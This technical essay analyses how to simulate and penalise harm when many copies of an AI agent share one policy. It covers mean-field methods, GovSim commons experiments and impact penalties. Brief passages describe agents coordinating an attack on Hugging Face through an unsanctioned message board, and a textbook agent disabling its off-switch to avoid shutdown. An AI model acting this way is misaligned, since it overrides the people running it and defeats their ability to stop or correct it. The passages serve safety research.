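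Even with an accurate correlation between pairs of copies, the developer has to model what causes it, because the same correlation can produce different risks. If the lake has a common draw on one occasion in ten, any two copies' choices have a correlation of 0.1, and 1,000 copies cause a collapse about 2% of the time. Suppose instead that all the copies have the same probability of using the hook on each occasion, and that this probability varies around 0.2 according to a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. If the spread is set to give the same correlation of 0.1, the probability of collapse is about 30%. The risk is higher because moderate shifts are common and many of them pass 25%, whereas in the first case the copies rarely move together, although they all do so when it happens.

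### Sampling the common noise

The mean-field method can include shared randomness. Carmona and Laurière add a common shock to the update of the population's shares. In their cybersecurity example, the shock is a change in the intensity of attacks. The randomness specific to each computer averages out, but the shock moves the shares of infected and defended computers.

The remedy that follows from their update is to sample the common noise and calculate one distribution for each sample. If k labels the sample and ε is the common shock, the update is

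μᵏₜ₊₁ = Φ(μᵏₜ, hₜ, εᵏₜ₊₁)

where μ is the distribution of states, h gives the action probabilities under the common policy, and Φ is the mean-field update. With K samples, the estimated value is

(1/K) Σₖ Σₜ γᵗ r(μᵏₜ, hₜ)

The developer needs to score each sample before averaging. When one occasion in ten has a common draw, there are only three cases, so the developer can list them instead of sampling:

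| Case | Probability | Share using the hook | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 0.90 | 20% | Fish survive |
| Common draw, nobody acts | 0.08 | 0% | Fish survive |
| Common draw, everybody acts | 0.02 | 100% | Collapse |

For a large population, scoring the cases separately gives the right probability of collapse, 0.02. Averaging the shares first gives a share of 20%, which implies that the fish always survive. For a small population, the developer should also include the normal spread within the first case.

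The general convergence result that Carmona and Laurière state also covers common shocks. In a large population, the actual distribution approaches the one calculated for the shocks that occurred. They also point out that a planner's own random choices do not average out. If a developer tosses a coin to decide which of two policies every copy will run that day, the toss counts as common noise. So do the choices of a single agent that directs thousands of others, because the theory assumes that no single agent has much influence on the rest.

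Using a distribution saves the work of simulating each copy, but finding a rare common shock, such as one that occurs once in 1,000 occasions, still takes as many samples as in a direct simulation. The developer also has to know what the shocks are. If nobody thought of the noon forecast as a common input, no sample will include it, however many the developer draws.

### Several kinds of agent

A population can contain copies with different tools, or agents from several companies. *On the Approximation of Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL)* (Mondal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) divides the population into classes of interchangeable agents. Its example is a ride-hailing service whose vehicles differ in capacity and range. The mean-field calculation then tracks a distribution for each class.

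The error depends on how the classes affect the agents. If each class matters in proportion to its share of the whole population, the error is at most a constant times

(1/N) Σₖ √N_k

If what matters is how the members of each class are distributed among themselves, whatever the size of the class, the error is at most a constant times

Σₖ 1/√N_k

The constants differ, but both grow with the square roots of the numbers of states and actions. With a single class, both sums reduce to 1/√N. For 10,000 agents, they are:

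| Classes | Effect in proportion to size | Effect regardless of size |
|---|---|---|
| One class of 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Two classes of 5,000 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| 9,900 and 100 | 0.011 | 0.110 |
| Ten classes of 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.316 |

Chance can easily move the shares in a class of 100 agents by several percentage points. This noise hardly matters if the class counts only as 1% of the population. But if its members are supervisors whose approval rate affects every other agent, the error bound becomes ten times as large. Simulating the 100 supervisors individually and using a distribution for the other 9,900 agents would avoid most of this error.

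Mondal and colleagues also consider agents that respond only to the combined distribution of the whole population. The bound then has the same form as in the first case, plus a term proportional to 1/√N.

These results still require the agents within a class to be interchangeable and to make their draws independently. Rewards and transitions must also change smoothly and depend on shares rather than absolute numbers. An online archive that can serve 15 agents at once breaks this last condition if the population grows and the archive's capacity doesn't. Those 15 agents are 15% of a population of 100 but 0.15% of 10,000, so a developer has to recalculate the threshold for each population size.

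### Uneven networks

Agents can also be alike but interact with different neighbors, as traffic lights do when each mainly affects the junctions around it. Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2022), in *Can Mean Field Control (MFC) Approximate Cooperative Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL)*, give each pair of agents a weight W(i, j) for how strongly agent j affects agent i. Agent i then responds to its own weighted version of the population's distribution:

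μⁱ(x) = Σⱼ W(i, j) · [1 if agent j is in state x, otherwise 0]

They report that an ordinary mean field, which ignores the network, still has an error of order 1/√N under three main conditions. The weights must be doubly stochastic, meaning that the influences on each agent sum to 1 and so do the influences it has on others. Transitions must change smoothly. The reward must be affine in the distributions an agent sees, meaning a weighted sum of the shares plus a term for the agent's own state and action.

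The reward needs to be affine because doubly stochastic weights make the agents' different views average out to the distribution of the whole population. The average of an affine reward then depends only on that distribution, which isn't true of a reward with a threshold. Suppose 1,000 copies fish in 50 separate lakes, with 20 copies at each lake, and each uses the hook independently with probability 0.2. The weights are doubly stochastic if each copy gives equal weight to the 20 at its own lake. The share of users in the whole population will almost certainly stay below 25%, but each lake has a 19.6% chance of collapse, so about ten of the 50 will lose their fish. If the harm were proportional to the number of users, dividing the copies among lakes wouldn't change the expected total.

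The paper states its result for any doubly stochastic network, but a simple case suggests that this is too broad. Suppose half the agents start in state 0 and half in state 1. Each agent changes state with a probability equal to the share of state 1 that it sees, and its reward is also that share. If every agent sees only itself, the weights are still doubly stochastic, the transitions are smooth and the reward is affine. All the agents in state 1 then move to state 0, and those in state 0 stay there. But the mean-field calculation keeps half the agents in state 1 forever, however large N is. A developer should therefore make sure that each copy responds to many others, or simulate the network directly.

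Mondal and colleagues assume independent draws, as the error theorem does, so a doubly stochastic network doesn't correct the error caused by a common draw.

### Choosing a method and checking it

Carmona and Laurière recommend modeling agents individually when there are few of them, when they differ, or when particular pairs affect each other strongly. They recommend a mean field for very large populations of interchangeable agents that respond to aggregates. For a developer testing universal adoption, a reasonable procedure is:

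1. Simulate every copy if the computing budget allows it at the planned population size, with enough rollouts to find rare harms. The mean field then has no advantage except speed.
2. Otherwise, list everything that could affect many copies together, such as shared inputs, prompts, updates, outages and influential agents. Give each a probability and sample it.
3. Sort the copies into classes. Simulate individually any class that is small but influential, and any part of the network where copies respond to only a few neighbors.
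4. Run the mean-field calculation for each sample of the common noise. Record how close the shares come to every threshold, and compare the distance with √(p(1 − p)/N).
5. Simulate populations of growing size, such as 25, 100 and 400 copies, and compare them with the mean-field answer.

For the comparison in step 5, the developer should keep thresholds and capacities at the same share of the population. A lake that collapses at five users out of 20 should collapse at 25 out of 100. Otherwise the problem changes with the population size, and the simulations may not approach a single mean-field answer.

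The gap between the simulations and the mean-field answer should then shrink toward zero, but three sizes may not be enough to show whether it does. In the lake with an occasional common draw, a mean-field calculation that overlooks the draw predicts no collapse. The simulated probability of collapse is 0.196 with 20 copies, 0.099 with 100 and 0.026 with 400. This looks like steady convergence to zero, but the probability never falls below 0.02, however many copies there are.

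The problem shows up sooner in the variation between runs. When the copies draw independently, the standard deviation of the share using the hook is 9 percentage points for 20 copies, 4 for 100 and 2 for 400, halving each time the population quadruples. When they occasionally share a draw, it is 15 points for 20 copies and stays at about 13 from 100 copies upward. If the standard deviation stops shrinking as the population grows, something is still moving the copies together.

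This check works only if the simulation contains the common draw. If the developer gives every simulated copy its own independent inputs, the simulations will agree with the mean-field estimate and both will be wrong. The developer should repeat the test on real copies, recording how many of them take the action on each occasion and comparing the variance of that share with p(1 − p)/N. The records have to cover many occasions. If all the copies act together on 2% of them, the developer needs about 150 occasions for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once.

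## Simulating populations of language-model agents

A developer simulating 10,000 copies of a language-model agent can run the actual agent 10,000 times instead of approximating it. The� simulation still has to approximate the people, companies and services around the copies, because nobody can run those. Its results can therefore be much more reliable for the copies than for everyone else.

For such an agent, the policy includes everything that affects its choices: the model's weights, the prompt, the sampling settings, the tools, and the rule for what goes into memory. At step t, copy i draws its action from

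aᵢₜ ~ π(· | prompt, mᵢₜ, oᵢₜ)

where oᵢₜ is what the copy observes and mᵢₜ is the current content of its memory. Policy substitution gives every copy the same π, prompt and tools, but the memories should differ, because deployed copies will have worked for different users. If every copy starts with an empty memory, the simulation tests only the first day.

A small change to the prompt can change an agent's policy. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) asked eight models to vote on a law that would permanently remove one member of a group sharing a fishery. When the law named the voter, approval ranged from 2.5% to 91%, depending on a single sentence of framing. A developer should therefore run the simulation with the exact prompt planned for release and repeat it after every edit.

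The simulated tools also have to connect the copies wherever the real ones would. If each copy gets its own version of an online archive, the simulation won't show that 10,000 copies downloading at once could overload the real one. Copies can also interact through channels that a simulator leaves out. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face through an unsanctioned message board.

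### Five copies and a shared lake

GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation) is an early direct test of language models under universal adoption. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave five copies of one model a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the copies privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and discuss them. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends permanently. Two other versions have the same arithmetic but replace the lake with a pasture or a polluted river.

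If the lake holds h tons and the copies catch H in total, next month's stock is

min(100, 2(h − H))

The copies can therefore take half the stock each month without reducing it, which is 10 tons each when the lake is full. If they ever take more, returning to 10 tons each is not enough, because the shortfall doubles each month unless they cut back further. For example, if the copies catch 51 tons in the first month and 50 in every later month, the stock falls to 98, 96, 92, 84, 68 and 36 tons, and the seventh catch empties the lake.

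The researchers ran each model five times in each of the three versions, for up to 12 months. They measured how many months the resource lasted and what share of runs lasted all 12 months.

| Model | Runs lasting 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 |

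Eight other models in the main results never reached the end and lasted less than two months on average. The order of the top three is uncertain. GPT-4o succeeded in 8 of 15 runs, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 27% to 79%.

Discussion helped the copies restrain themselves. When Piatti and colleagues removed it for the four models that had survived more than 10% of the time, overuse rose by 22%. In another test, GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a sustainable pattern before a newcomer that sought only its own profit joined them. With the newcomer, the share of runs lasting 12 months fell from 53% to 33%.

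One of the GovSim researchers, Max Kleiman-Weiner, also worked on the lake experiments with human participants, and GovSim includes a test of the same idea. The researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that the shared resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a given amount. The amount was the sustainable limit for the current stock. On average, the resource then lasted four months longer and the total gain rose by 29 units. (These averages leave out Claude-3 Opus, which was too expensive to run again, and two cases that had already reached the maximum.)

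That sentence prompts the agent to think about everyone acting alike, and it also supplies the result of a calculation that the models often got wrong. When models had to choose a sustainable harvest on their own, none did so more than 30% of the time. Differences in this skill accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time between models.

### Which results held up

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery version with three runs per setting. Every model tested in both studies passed or failed as it had in the original. Among the newly added models, DeepSeek-V3 lasted 12 months without the extra sentence. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month without it, but with it lasted all 12 months and caught the maximum sustainable amount. The two Llama-2 models failed in the first month with or without it.

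The sentence also helped agents that had been too careful. Without it, GPT-4o survived but caught only 71 tons per agent out of a sustainable 120, a loss that survival time alone does not show. With the sentence, the catch rose to 116 tons.

Three successful runs out of three are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 63%.

Curvo and colleagues also mixed copies of GPT-4o-mini with copies of DeepSeek-V3, which comes close to measuring the effect of a policy as more agents adopt it:

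| GPT-4o-mini copies out of five | Average months survived |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.0 |

A single GPT-4o-mini agent would have looked harmless in a pilot. It overfished in the first month, before the agents could talk, but cut back when the others proposed a limit. When more copies overfished, too few fish were left for the discussion to help. The result also depends on the other agents, because a group of one GPT-4o-mini agent and four GPT-4-turbo agents lasted only 3.7 months.

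The description of the task also mattered. A version in which housemates had to remove accumulating trash was mathematically equivalent to the fishery, but nearly every model kept the house livable, including GPT-4o-mini and both Llama-3 models without any extra sentence. A developer who tests copies on one shared resource can't assume they'll treat another the same way, even if the payoffs match.

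*Reproducibility Study* (Silverio and colleagues, 2026) found that a model with 14 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, could sustain the resource, whereas Piatti and colleagues had concluded that only the largest models could. It confirmed that the universalization sentence improves results but, unlike the original study, attributed most of the gain to the number in that sentence. Prompts with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones.

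*[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) varied how abstract the prompt was and reached a compatible conclusion. Older models gained a lot from an explicit limit, while newer ones coped better when the limit was only implied. This suggests that developers calculate the safe amount outside the agents and give it to them, instead of relying on them to work out what would happen if everyone did the same.

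Van Erven and colleagues also found that models trained for reasoning outperformed general-purpose models of similar size. This result may not apply to other games. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites a study in which agents shared a public good and could pay to punish those who contributed too little. The reasoning models in that study avoided paying for punishment and contributed less.

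Newer models still fail when the task is harder. In Rehm's version of the fishery, each of five agents needs seven units a month to stay in. The eight models tested included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. When fish were plentiful, all five agents survived for 12 months in 52.5% of 40 runs. This rose to 75% when the agents could also write and vote on binding laws, though the difference loses statistical significance after correcting for multiple comparisons. When the lake shrank until it could support only four agents, survival was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them. The agents often drafted laws to remove a member but almost always voted them down.

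### Why identical copies collide

In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim with five copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B that could not communicate. Over 150 games, the resource lasted an average of about three of the 12 rounds (26.5%). Asking each copy to predict the others and respond to the prediction raised the average to only 32.2%; a copy that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first.

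The paper's own prompt instructs each copy to work out from the shared situation whether the group must divide the resource, and then to take the share that matches its label (A0 to A4). With this prompt, the resource lasted 85.2% of the 12 rounds. Agents given the other prompts had the same labels, so a label seems to help only when the policy also includes a way to use it.

Yuan and colleagues also prove a limit on what copies can do without such a difference between them. Suppose N copies each choose one of K targets, independently and with the same probabilities. The chance that they all choose different targets is at most

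(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K)

If each copy chooses independently and uniformly at random, the chance that all of them choose differently is 7/8 for two copies and eight targets. For twenty copies and twenty fishing permits, it is about 2 in 100 million, whatever model they run. If the prompt gives each copy a different number and the policy is "take the permit with your number", no two copies take the same permit. All twenty still follow one policy, since the number is part of what each copy observes. If the deployed copies will have these numbers but the simulated ones don't, the simulation tests a different policy from the one that will run.

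### What ten thousand agents cost

Suppose 10,000 agents run for 50 steps, and each step uses 2,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. One rollout then takes

10,000 × 50 × 2,000 = 1,000,000,000 tokens

At p dollars per million tokens, a rollout of one billion tokens costs 1,000p dollars, or $1,000 at an illustrative price of $1. The 2,995 rollouts needed for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 harm at least once would cost about $3 million. Matching baseline rollouts could double that to about $6 million. At 10 cents per million tokens, the total would be about $600,000.

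Academic budgets can limit even simulations of five agents. Curvo and colleagues had about 70 hours of computing time for their whole study, and they left out the Claude models because of the cost.

The 2,000-token figure also assumes that each agent reads only a little about the others. If all 10,000 agents write a 50-token message at every step and read everyone's messages, each must process about 500,000 tokens per step. The rollout then takes 250 billion tokens instead of one billion. Piatti and colleagues raise this problem when discussing larger populations, since each agent in GovSim responds to what all the others did and said.

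### From thousands of agents to a billion

Large simulators avoid most of this computation by running the full language model less often. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes AgentSociety and OASIS. AgentSociety places more than 10,000 agents in a simulated city where they travel, work and buy things. OASIS, from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), simulates social media platforms such as X and Reddit with up to a million agents. *YuLan-OneSim* (2025) lists AgentScope as another system that has reached a million agents.

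In OASIS, only some of the agents are active at any time, and some of their actions don't require a call to the language model. Suppose that 5% of a million agents are active at each step and that half of their actions need a call. Over 50 steps at 2,000 tokens a call, the simulation would use 2.5 billion tokens, compared with 100 billion if it called the model for every agent at every step.

The simulated result of universal adoption can depend on which copies are active at each step. If the simulator activates a random 5% of the copies at each step, they will never all act together, but in a real deployment a news story could activate every copy at once. The developer has to use activation times from the real deployment and include the events that activate many copies together.

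Simulations can also reduce compute by replacing the language model with a smaller model trained to reproduce its outputs. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) presents Light Society, which combines full language models with these smaller models, called distilled surrogates. Light Society has simulated up to a billion agents spreading opinions and playing trust games, in which one player decides how much to entrust to another.

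Surrogates are a reasonable way to represent people, since any model of a person is approximate. But using them for the copies gives up the main advantage of policy substitution, which is that the developer can run the real policy. If the full model does something harmful only in a rare situation that makes up 1% of the test, a surrogate that never does it but is otherwise identical will still match the full model 99% of the time. A developer could use surrogates for ordinary moments and the full model whenever a shared resource is close to its limit, provided the simulator can detect those moments.

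The number of agents in a simulation is weak evidence of its accuracy. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025), a review of language models in social research, covers eight simulation studies. It distinguishes simulations from replications of known experiments and notes that simulations often lack benchmark data or a human baseline. According to the review, large runs of the OASIS simulator produce herd effects, polarization and the spread of misinformation. A developer needs to know how large such effects will be, and this requires comparing the simulator's predictions with events that were not used to build or tune it.

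Suppose a simulator predicts that 20% of users will adopt some behavior, and its predictions of past events have typically been off by 6 percentage points. If harm starts at 25%, the prediction doesn't rule it out. Simulating more agents won't reduce this error, because it comes from how each person is modeled.

A simulation that matches past events well may still be wrong about a new policy, because nobody has yet observed the population after every copy adopted it. For example, people who shared an archive with a few agents last year may, when thousands of agents use it, start downloading files early in case the archive fails.

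### Giving each agent a summary of the crowd

A hybrid method keeps the language model for individual decisions and replaces the record of what everyone else did with a mean-field summary. In general form, it has four steps:

1. Write a short text that describes the population at the start.
2. Give this text to the next batch of agents, together with each agent's own situation, and let the language model choose their actions.
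3. Update the text with what the batch did.
4. Repeat with the next batch.

A 200-token summary replaces the 500,000 tokens that each agent would otherwise read about the others. *MF-LLM* (2025) uses such a summary for N agents that act in batches. Each agent's state is a text that includes its role, preferences and observations, and its action can be any text. Larger batches make the simulation faster but capture only coarser changes in the population.

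Batch size can determine the outcome. Take the twenty-person lake, where the fish die if more than five copies use the hook, and the policy "use the hook if fewer than five others are using it". Each copy reads how many others were using the hook before its batch began:

| Copies per batch | Copies that use the hook | Fish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Survive |
| 2 | 6 | Die |
| 4 | 8 | Die |
| 5 | 5 | Survive |
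| 10 | 10 | Die |
| 20 | 20 | Die |

Batches of five give the same result here as single copies, but batches of two don't, so smaller batches are not always safer. The right batch size depends on how many real copies will decide before they can see one another's choices. A developer who picks the batch size to save computing time may test timing that doesn't match real use.

The summary can also add common noise. If a language model writes the summary and wrongly writes that few copies are using the hook, every copy in the next batch reads the same error. The developer should generate several summaries from the same actions, continue the simulation from each one, and check how much the results differ.

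The proof that the mean-field error shrinks like 1/√N doesn't cover this method, because free text allows abrupt changes in behavior. Replacing "few" with "some" in a summary might change what thousands of copies do. A summary that gives exact counts for each shared resource would reduce this risk.

The MF-LLM framework includes a tuning algorithm, IB-Tune, to bring the simulation closer to real-world data. Tuning makes sense for simulated people, but tuning the copies of the AI agent would change the policy under test. A simulation that contains both should therefore tune only the model that represents people.

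### Simulated people who are too alike or too cooperative

Language models can be poor substitutes for people even in simple tasks. In Ezaki and colleagues' two-road experiments, people took the less crowded road, while agents given the same warning avoided it. A traffic planner who used those agents to represent commuters would have predicted a jam on the wrong road.

*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) gives an example of excessive cooperation. The prompt described a shared stock of supplies that agents could exhaust, but in the simulation the stock always recovered, and no agent's withdrawals affected anyone else. Each agent only had to take enough to stay solvent. The Claude agents took very little, sacrificing their own solvency to protect the stock.

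The evidence comes from one environment, one temperature setting and one prompt order. It is also unclear why the models cooperate. One explanation is that companies train them to be agreeable after the initial training on text. If so, models without this later training should cooperate less, but the paper cites a 2026 study by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos that found they cooperate more. The paper also argues that a payoff written in a prompt is not a real stake for a model.

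Language models aren't always too cooperative. The Qwen copies that Yuan and colleagues tested exhausted their resource in about three rounds. The direction of the error therefore seems to depend on the model and the situation, so a developer can't correct it by making every simulated person a little greedier.

Either error can hide harm. Suppose five copies have permits to use the hook and share the lake with fifteen people. If the simulated people always hold back, the fish survive in the simulation. But if each real person uses the hook with probability 10%, there is a 79% chance that at least one does and the fish die. If the simulated people are instead too greedy, and six of them use the hook in every rollout, the fish die even in the baseline, so the comparison shows no harm from the copies.

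Another problem is that simulated people can behave more uniformly than real people. If they all download from an archive at the hour that seems most sensible, the simulation can predict an overload that would not happen in reality, because real people spread their downloads over the day.

One approach is to give simulated people more varied backgrounds. Light Society bases its agents on demographic profiles from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. This should help where people differ because of their age, country or beliefs. But one model still processes all the profiles, so if it wrongly predicts how people react to a traffic warning, the same error can affect every simulated commuter.

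Another reply is that these traits are errors only when the agents represent people. If a developer plans to deploy copies of Claude, a simulation should include whatever uniformity and excessive caution those copies have. Their behavior in the supply experiment might accurately predict how they would treat a real stock of supplies, as long as the real task looks the same to them and the prompt doesn't change.

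It is safer to simulate the people with several models of their behavior than with one. In the lake example, the developer could simulate people who never use the hook, people who use it at a rate estimated from past records, and people who use it whenever they gain from it. If the copies' policy is harmless under all three models, errors about people matter less. If the result depends on the model, the developer should study real users before spending more on larger simulations.

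## Putting the universal outcome into an impact penalty

A developer who forecasts that twenty copies of an agent will empty the lake can decide not to release the policy, or can include the forecast in the reward so that training favors policies that do no damage when every copy follows them. Impact penalties suit this purpose because they already compare the world after an action with a baseline. Researchers designed the two best-known penalties, attainable utility preservation and relative reachability, for a single agent.

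### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) assumes that a designer will probably leave something important out of the reward, so it gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task. If a factory robot spills paint, every goal that needs a clean floor becomes harder to achieve, even if the designer never mentioned paint. An action that makes many goals easier or harder to achieve probably also affects whatever the designer forgot.

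The penalty for taking action a in state s is

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here ∅ is the no-op, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The agent's reward is its task reward minus the scaled penalty.

The formula can miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent will be switched off unless it disables the off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch at the first step incurs a penalty of only 1, because an agent that did nothing at that step could still disable the switch at the next. With a discount factor of 0.996, the difference in attainable utility between staying on and being off is 250. Turner and colleagues correct this by using a model to simulate several more no-ops after both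 the action and the initial no-op, then comparing the attainable utilities at the end.

They tested the method in five small grid worlds, with 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. The possible side effects were pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt that would destroy it, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person. The version with a model achieved the best outcome in all five, while an agent with no penalty failed three. As few as five random goals were enough to prevent side effects. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test because of the delay.

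### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues penalize the loss of states that the agent could otherwise have reached. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max_π E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y under policy π, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 1, R is the highest probability of ever getting there. The penalty for being in state s instead of the baseline state b is the average loss of reachability over all the states in the set S:

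d(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Taking the maximum with zero means only losses count, and averaging makes the penalty grow with the damage. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred.

In one of their test worlds, an agent had to push a box out of its way, and no push was fully reversible. The simpler penalty was at its maximum whichever way the agent pushed, so it took the shorter route, which left the box stuck in a corner. With relative reachability or attainable utility, the agent pushed the box to a place where it could move the box again. When Krakovna and colleagues compared each step with doing nothing at that step, both penalties also stopped the agent from taking a customer's sushi off a conveyor belt and from putting a rescued vase back on one.

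Attainable utility reduces to relative reachability when the penalty counts only losses and each state has its own auxiliary goal, worth 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise. This holds apart from some details about states the agent can visit twice. A method of universalizing one penalty can therefore also universalize the other.

### What followed

Exact relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states, which is impractical outside small worlds. Attainable utility, however, has been tested in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a single auxiliary goal derived from random exploration. On four tasks, the agent's side effects were about 28%, 39%, 63% and 75% of those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty. The agent also earned 11% more reward on one task, but less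 on another.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) later restated the problem as a game in which a person tells the AI its real objective only after it has begun to act. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted the penalty for language-model agents by replacing the Q-values with scores from a group of overseers. This penalty still compares one agent's action with a baseline action. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) likewise describes attainable utility preservation as protecting a single agent's future options.

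### The nearest proposals for groups

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) listed the side effects of groups of agents as an open question, because earlier work had studied only one agent's effects. Rustagi and Saisubramanian have since proposed a joint penalty for the side effects that several agents cause together. Their method estimates how much each agent contributed and turns the joint penalty into individual penalties, so that each agent can plan on its own. The penalty covers only damage by the agents actually present, so it would not penalize five copies in a pilot if their policy does damage only when twenty copies adopt it.

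Economists have put universal adoption directly into an agent's objective. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) describes *homo moralis*, a model by Alger and Weibull in which a person's utility is

(1 − k) · payoff(x, y) + k · payoff(x, x)

where x is the person's own choice and y is the other player's. At k = 0 the person is purely self-interested, and at k = 1 they make the choice that would be best if everyone made it. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses a similar weight to describe the choices of language-model agents.

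In the lake example, each user gains 1, and everyone loses 10 if the fish population collapses. A copy with this kind of objective values being the only user at (1 − k) · 1 + k · (−9), or 1 − 10k, so it doesn't use the hook if k is greater than 0.1. This works only if the payoff includes the loss of the fish. If the designer counted only this week's catch, universal use would also be worth 1 to each copy, and no value of k would stop them. Impact penalties are meant to address this kind of omission.

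No published impact penalty seems to compare universal adoption with a baseline. The formulas below combine published parts, and no experiment has tested them.

### Putting the policy in every copy

The single-agent penalties compare one action with one no-op. The universalized version compares two populations:

1. Give policy π to every copy and estimate the state after a chosen number of steps, s_π.
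2. From the same starting state, have every copy do nothing, and estimate the resulting state, s_∅.
3. For each auxiliary goal, calculate the utility Vᵢ that is still attainable in each state. For relative reachability, calculate which states are still reachable.
4. Repeat over many random draws and compare the two worlds.

The universalized attainable-utility penalty is then

P_AU(π) = Σᵢ |E[Vᵢ(s_π)] − E[Vᵢ(s_∅)]|

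and the universalized reachability penalty is

P_RR(π) = E[d(s_π; s_∅)]

Any of the three methods (counting the interested copies, simulating every copy or using a mean field) can supply s_π.

The original method penalizes each action as the agent takes it. Here the penalty applies to a whole policy, so a learning algorithm would subtract it from the policy's value and estimate it again whenever the policy changes. That could require thousands of rollouts for every candidate policy. It takes less computation to train with a rough estimate and run the full calculation only on the few candidates that do best.

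P_AU takes the average before the absolute value, as the original formula does, because Q is already an expected value. It can therefore miss a gamble whose good and bad outcomes cancel out. Suppose a lake left alone keeps half its fish, which is worth 5. The copies toss one shared coin and then either restock the lake, making it worth 10, or empty it, making it worth 0. The average is still 5, so P_AU is zero. Taking the absolute difference in each pair of rollouts and then averaging gives a penalty of 5. This is safer, provided both rollouts in a pair use the same random draws. Otherwise a difference in weather between them would count as an effect of the policy.

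### The penalties at the lake

For example, a single auxiliary goal might be worth 10 if the fish survive and 0 if they don't. In the baseline nobody uses the hook, so the fish survive and the attainable utility is 10. With one user, the attainable utility is still 10, so the penalty is |10 − 10| = 0. With twenty users, it falls to 0, so the penalty is |0 − 10| = 10.

If each of the twenty copies independently uses the hook with probability 0.2, the probability that more than five use it is 0.196. The expected attainable utility is then 0.804 × 10 = 8.04, and the penalty is 1.96.

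For relative reachability, suppose the lake has three possible states: healthy, depleted and collapsed. The fish never recover, so the lake can only get worse. With γ = 1, all three states are reachable from a healthy lake, but from a collapsed lake only collapse is. The penalty for a collapse is therefore

(1/3) × [(1 − 0) + (1 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 2/3

In the table, the lake is assumed to collapse completely when more than five copies use the hook. If it only became depleted, the healthy lake would be the only state lost, and the penalty would be 1/3.

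| Policy | Attainable-utility penalty | Reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Only one copy uses the hook | 0 | 0 |
| Five copies with permits use it | 0 | 0 |
| Each copy uses it with probability 0.2, independently | 1.96 | 0.13 |
| One shared draw: all use it with probability 0.2 | 2.00 | 0.13 |
| All twenty use it | 10 | 0.67 |

A single-agent penalty would be zero in every row if each copy assumed that the others did nothing. The universalized penalty differs between a policy with permits and one without, so a developer can use it to choose between them.

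With 1,000 copies and the same 25% limit, the penalty falls to about 0.0005 for independent draws but stays at 2 for a shared draw.

### Whose options count

The penalty of 2/3 is based on the assumption that the whole group controls which state the lake enters next. One copy acting alone can't deplete a healthy lake, let alone make it collapse. If a state counts as reachable only when that one copy can bring it about while the others do nothing, the same collapse makes only the healthy state unreachable, and the penalty is 1/3.

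The difference can be larger when recovery requires cooperation. Suppose a depleted lake recovers if no more than five copies fish the following year. The twenty copies could together save the fish by stopping, so the utility attainable by the group is still 10 and the penalty is zero. But if the other nineteen keep fishing, a single copy cannot save the fish, and the utility it can attain is 0. The group measure is too optimistic if nobody will coordinate the recovery.

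A developer could avoid this by assuming that the copies continue with the policy under test. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) similarly suggests replacing the assumption that a single agent does nothing after it acts with alternatives such as the agent's current policy. If the penalty assumes that an agent does nothing after it jumps, it doesn't account for the landing the agent planned.

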